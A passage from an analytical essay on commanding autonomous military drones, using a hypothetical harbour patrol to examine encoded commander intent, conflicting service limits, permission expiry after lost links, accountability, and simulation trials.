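All these schemes depend on someone foreseeing roughly what will happen. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, according to a history that Devitt cites. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, add that the plan underestimated the Argentine defenders and that the British then struggled to tell how the battle was going. Human officers could at least change the plan once they understood it was wrong.

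Devitt's machines would check for differences between the live situation and the planned one. That helps with surprises the sensors can detect, such as fog or a sudden loss of fuel, but not with the commandos, who look exactly like the targets in the order to the drones' sensors. An expiry time protects the commandos even if nobody thought of them, because it does not depend on recognising the surprise. However, it also disarms the drones in many cases when nothing is wrong.

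Intent is also hard to encode because programmers can only write rules for cases somebody has thought of. The commander wants to protect the harbour, but the drones have a rule about fast boats with nobody visible aboard. A human pilot might notice that the two boats are heading away from the harbour and wonder why. Programmers could add direction to the rule, but then an enemy boat could approach in a zigzag and look harmless on every other leg.

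Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine the purpose as well as the rule, so that it could reason about such cases itself. Current AI models are far better at this than the software of a few years ago. But they also say that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure a machine's understanding, and mostly test whether people understand the machine. Until researchers have one, a commander can check a drone's interpretation only by testing the drone on many examples. It is therefore sensible to use intent only to make the machine more cautious. A drone could hold fire on boats leaving the harbour because attacking them would not serve the purpose, but it should not attack anything outside the permitted targets, even if doing so seemed to serve the purpose.

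### Limits that cannot both hold

Two services may each set careful limits for their drones that conflict with the other's. Taking the stricter limit resolves some conflicts. If the Army's drones must hold fire within 200 metres of a person and the Navy's within 500, a joint patrol can use 500. Other limits can't both be met, as when the Army requires drones crossing a harbour to stay above 300 metres to avoid its helicopters, while the Navy requires them to stay below 250 to avoid its patrol aircraft. Drones could also collide if their orders send both services' aircraft to the same holding point after losing contact, even though waiting there would be safe for either service's drones alone.

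Software could find conflicts like these before launch if both services wrote their limits in a common format. A person would then have to decide which rule to change. As a general principle, Devitt holds that higher commanders must understand the directive for each autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. That would make the joint commander's staff the natural choice to run the check, although Devitt does not discuss conflicts between services.

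Annett and Giordano want a common vocabulary for the US military, its allies and industry, which would help with the format. According to Just Security, people routinely mix up even basic terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". If the Navy called its harbour drones semi-autonomous and the Army called identical ones autonomous, the joint staff might wrongly expect the Navy's to hold fire after losing contact.

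### Who answers for a limit

If a Navy drone sinks the commandos at minute 18, the attack results from choices people made earlier. Perhaps two years before, an engineer tuned the software that failed to detect anyone under the cover. The joint commander approved the 15-minute rule before the launch and later let the boats head for the Navy's half. The Navy operator had no link to the drone and could not intervene.

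Devitt argues that people remain responsible for a decision when its effects come later, just as someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months on. But she holds a commander fully responsible only if the commander was free to decide, knew the relevant facts and could act on her own judgement. If the planners knew that jamming often cut the link for ten minutes and left this out, the commander who signed would not be fully responsible. Devitt warns against making a soldier the "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system he could not really control.

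Devitt also rejects a comparison with self-driving cars. Australia was considering a law that would make the software company liable for a crash while the automatic driver was on. She argues that the use of force in war is a political act, and that other countries need to be able to trace it to particular people. Hepworth and colleagues agree that a chain of human decisions always leads to a deployment, but they put more weight on the unit as a team.

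Annett and Giordano accurately describe responsibility as falling at every level from design to review, but an investigator still has to decide whose choice mattered most. In the harbour it was probably the choice of a 15-minute limit, since a shorter one would have prevented the attack whatever the camera showed. The joint commander would have a good defence if she had tested several lengths and chosen that one because the enemy boats were the greater danger, but a poor one if she had copied it from the last order. The drones would need to record which version of the order each was using and when it arrived, and her staff would need to record why she chose each limit.

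### Agreement before encoding

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Richard Farnell attributes the coalition's rapid dismantling of Iraq's command network in 1991 to commanders and staffs who already understood the problem in the same way, so they could act separately without constant coordination. Shared data alone would not have allowed that. In the harbour, both services could have a perfect map of the boats and still disagree about whether "nobody visible" means that the camera saw no one or that it had a clear enough view to be sure no one was there.

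If the two services disagree about what an order means, encoding it only hides the disagreement. Each service's engineers will turn the wording into their own test, and the two sets of drones will behave differently from the first minute, before any link has failed. Giving the order an expiry time would not prevent this.

Supporters of advance limits have a good reply, based partly on Farnell's own advice. He tells leaders to ask which assumptions a system makes visible, where people across the force interpret things differently, and which decisions they can safely delegate once they agree. Writing limits for a machine is a good way to raise these questions. Two staffs can both accept "use caution near civilians" for years, but they have to argue about what it means when a programmer asks for a distance in metres. Encoding limits can therefore produce some of the agreement Farnell wants,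 as long as the officers don't leave that argument to the programmer.

In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) suggest that many of the military's slow habits, such as repeating orders, discussing them in groups and paraphrasing them, exist because they build trust and a common purpose. The researchers are worried because new technology often replaces these habits.

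Madison and colleagues describe two kinds of briefing. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission and coordinate with their neighbours. The researchers partly blame a lack of face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where an A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly fired on US Marines.

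Having a machine repeat an order, as the vehicle in the story did, proves little. A more useful back brief would have each service's software show what it would do in ten awkward cases, including a fast boat heading out to sea. Army and Navy officers could watch together and stop at the first case where the systems differ. This might take an hour, which a staff can usually spare before a planned patrol but not in the middle of an attack.

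Madison and colleagues also stress that unity of effort must extend across echelons, the levels of command from headquarters down to small units. The commander at the top is now the final safeguard when the levels' efforts diverge. Limits set in advance weaken that safeguard because they matter most when she is out of contact.

McDowell and colleagues imagine software that would compensate for lost communications. In their scenario, jamming isolates several units during an attack. A major's planning tool estimates what each of the other units is likely to know and warns him that a battalion far to the west probably does not have the best plan among its options. A captain elsewhere gets a short message through to the battalion, and the units converge.

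Something similar could have helped in the harbour, even without an expiry. At minute 12, the joint staff could see that the Navy drones had not acknowledged the change. If someone could reach the commandos by radio, the commandos could wait in the Army's half for about three minutes, until the Navy drones received the change, though waiting in an open boat near an enemy beach is also dangerous. Or an Army drone could pass the order directly to a Navy drone, if the Navy's software accepted any message with the joint commander's digital signature. The services would have to agree on that beforehand.

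### What a trial would need

No published trial has put advance control directives, SYNTHComm or meaningful human command into practice, within one service or across several. The Army researchers' scenes are also imagined. Directive 3000.09 is actual policy, but the testing it requires of individual weapons does not show whether two services' weapons would keep to the same plan when an order changes. The Navy's flights of December 2025, in which drones defended patrol areas on command, came closer to the harbour case, but one service ran both drones, and the Navy did not mention any order reaching one of them late.

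A simulation would be a cheap way to start. Devitt describes a tool for AFSIM, a military wargaming simulator, that can delay messages, lose parts of them and make sensors less accurate. The tool needed more development before it could be formally validated. With such a tool, a joint staff could run the harbour patrol several hundred times, with link breaks lasting one to 20 minutes and permissions lasting two, five or ten. They would count the attacks made after permission had been withdrawn and the enemy boats that got through because the drones had disarmed.

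Those counts would help a commander choose how long a permission should last, but they would not show whether a Navy staff would let an Army headquarters disarm the Navy's drones by letting the permission expire. Testing that would require the participation of officers from both services who actually disagree about how long the permission should last.
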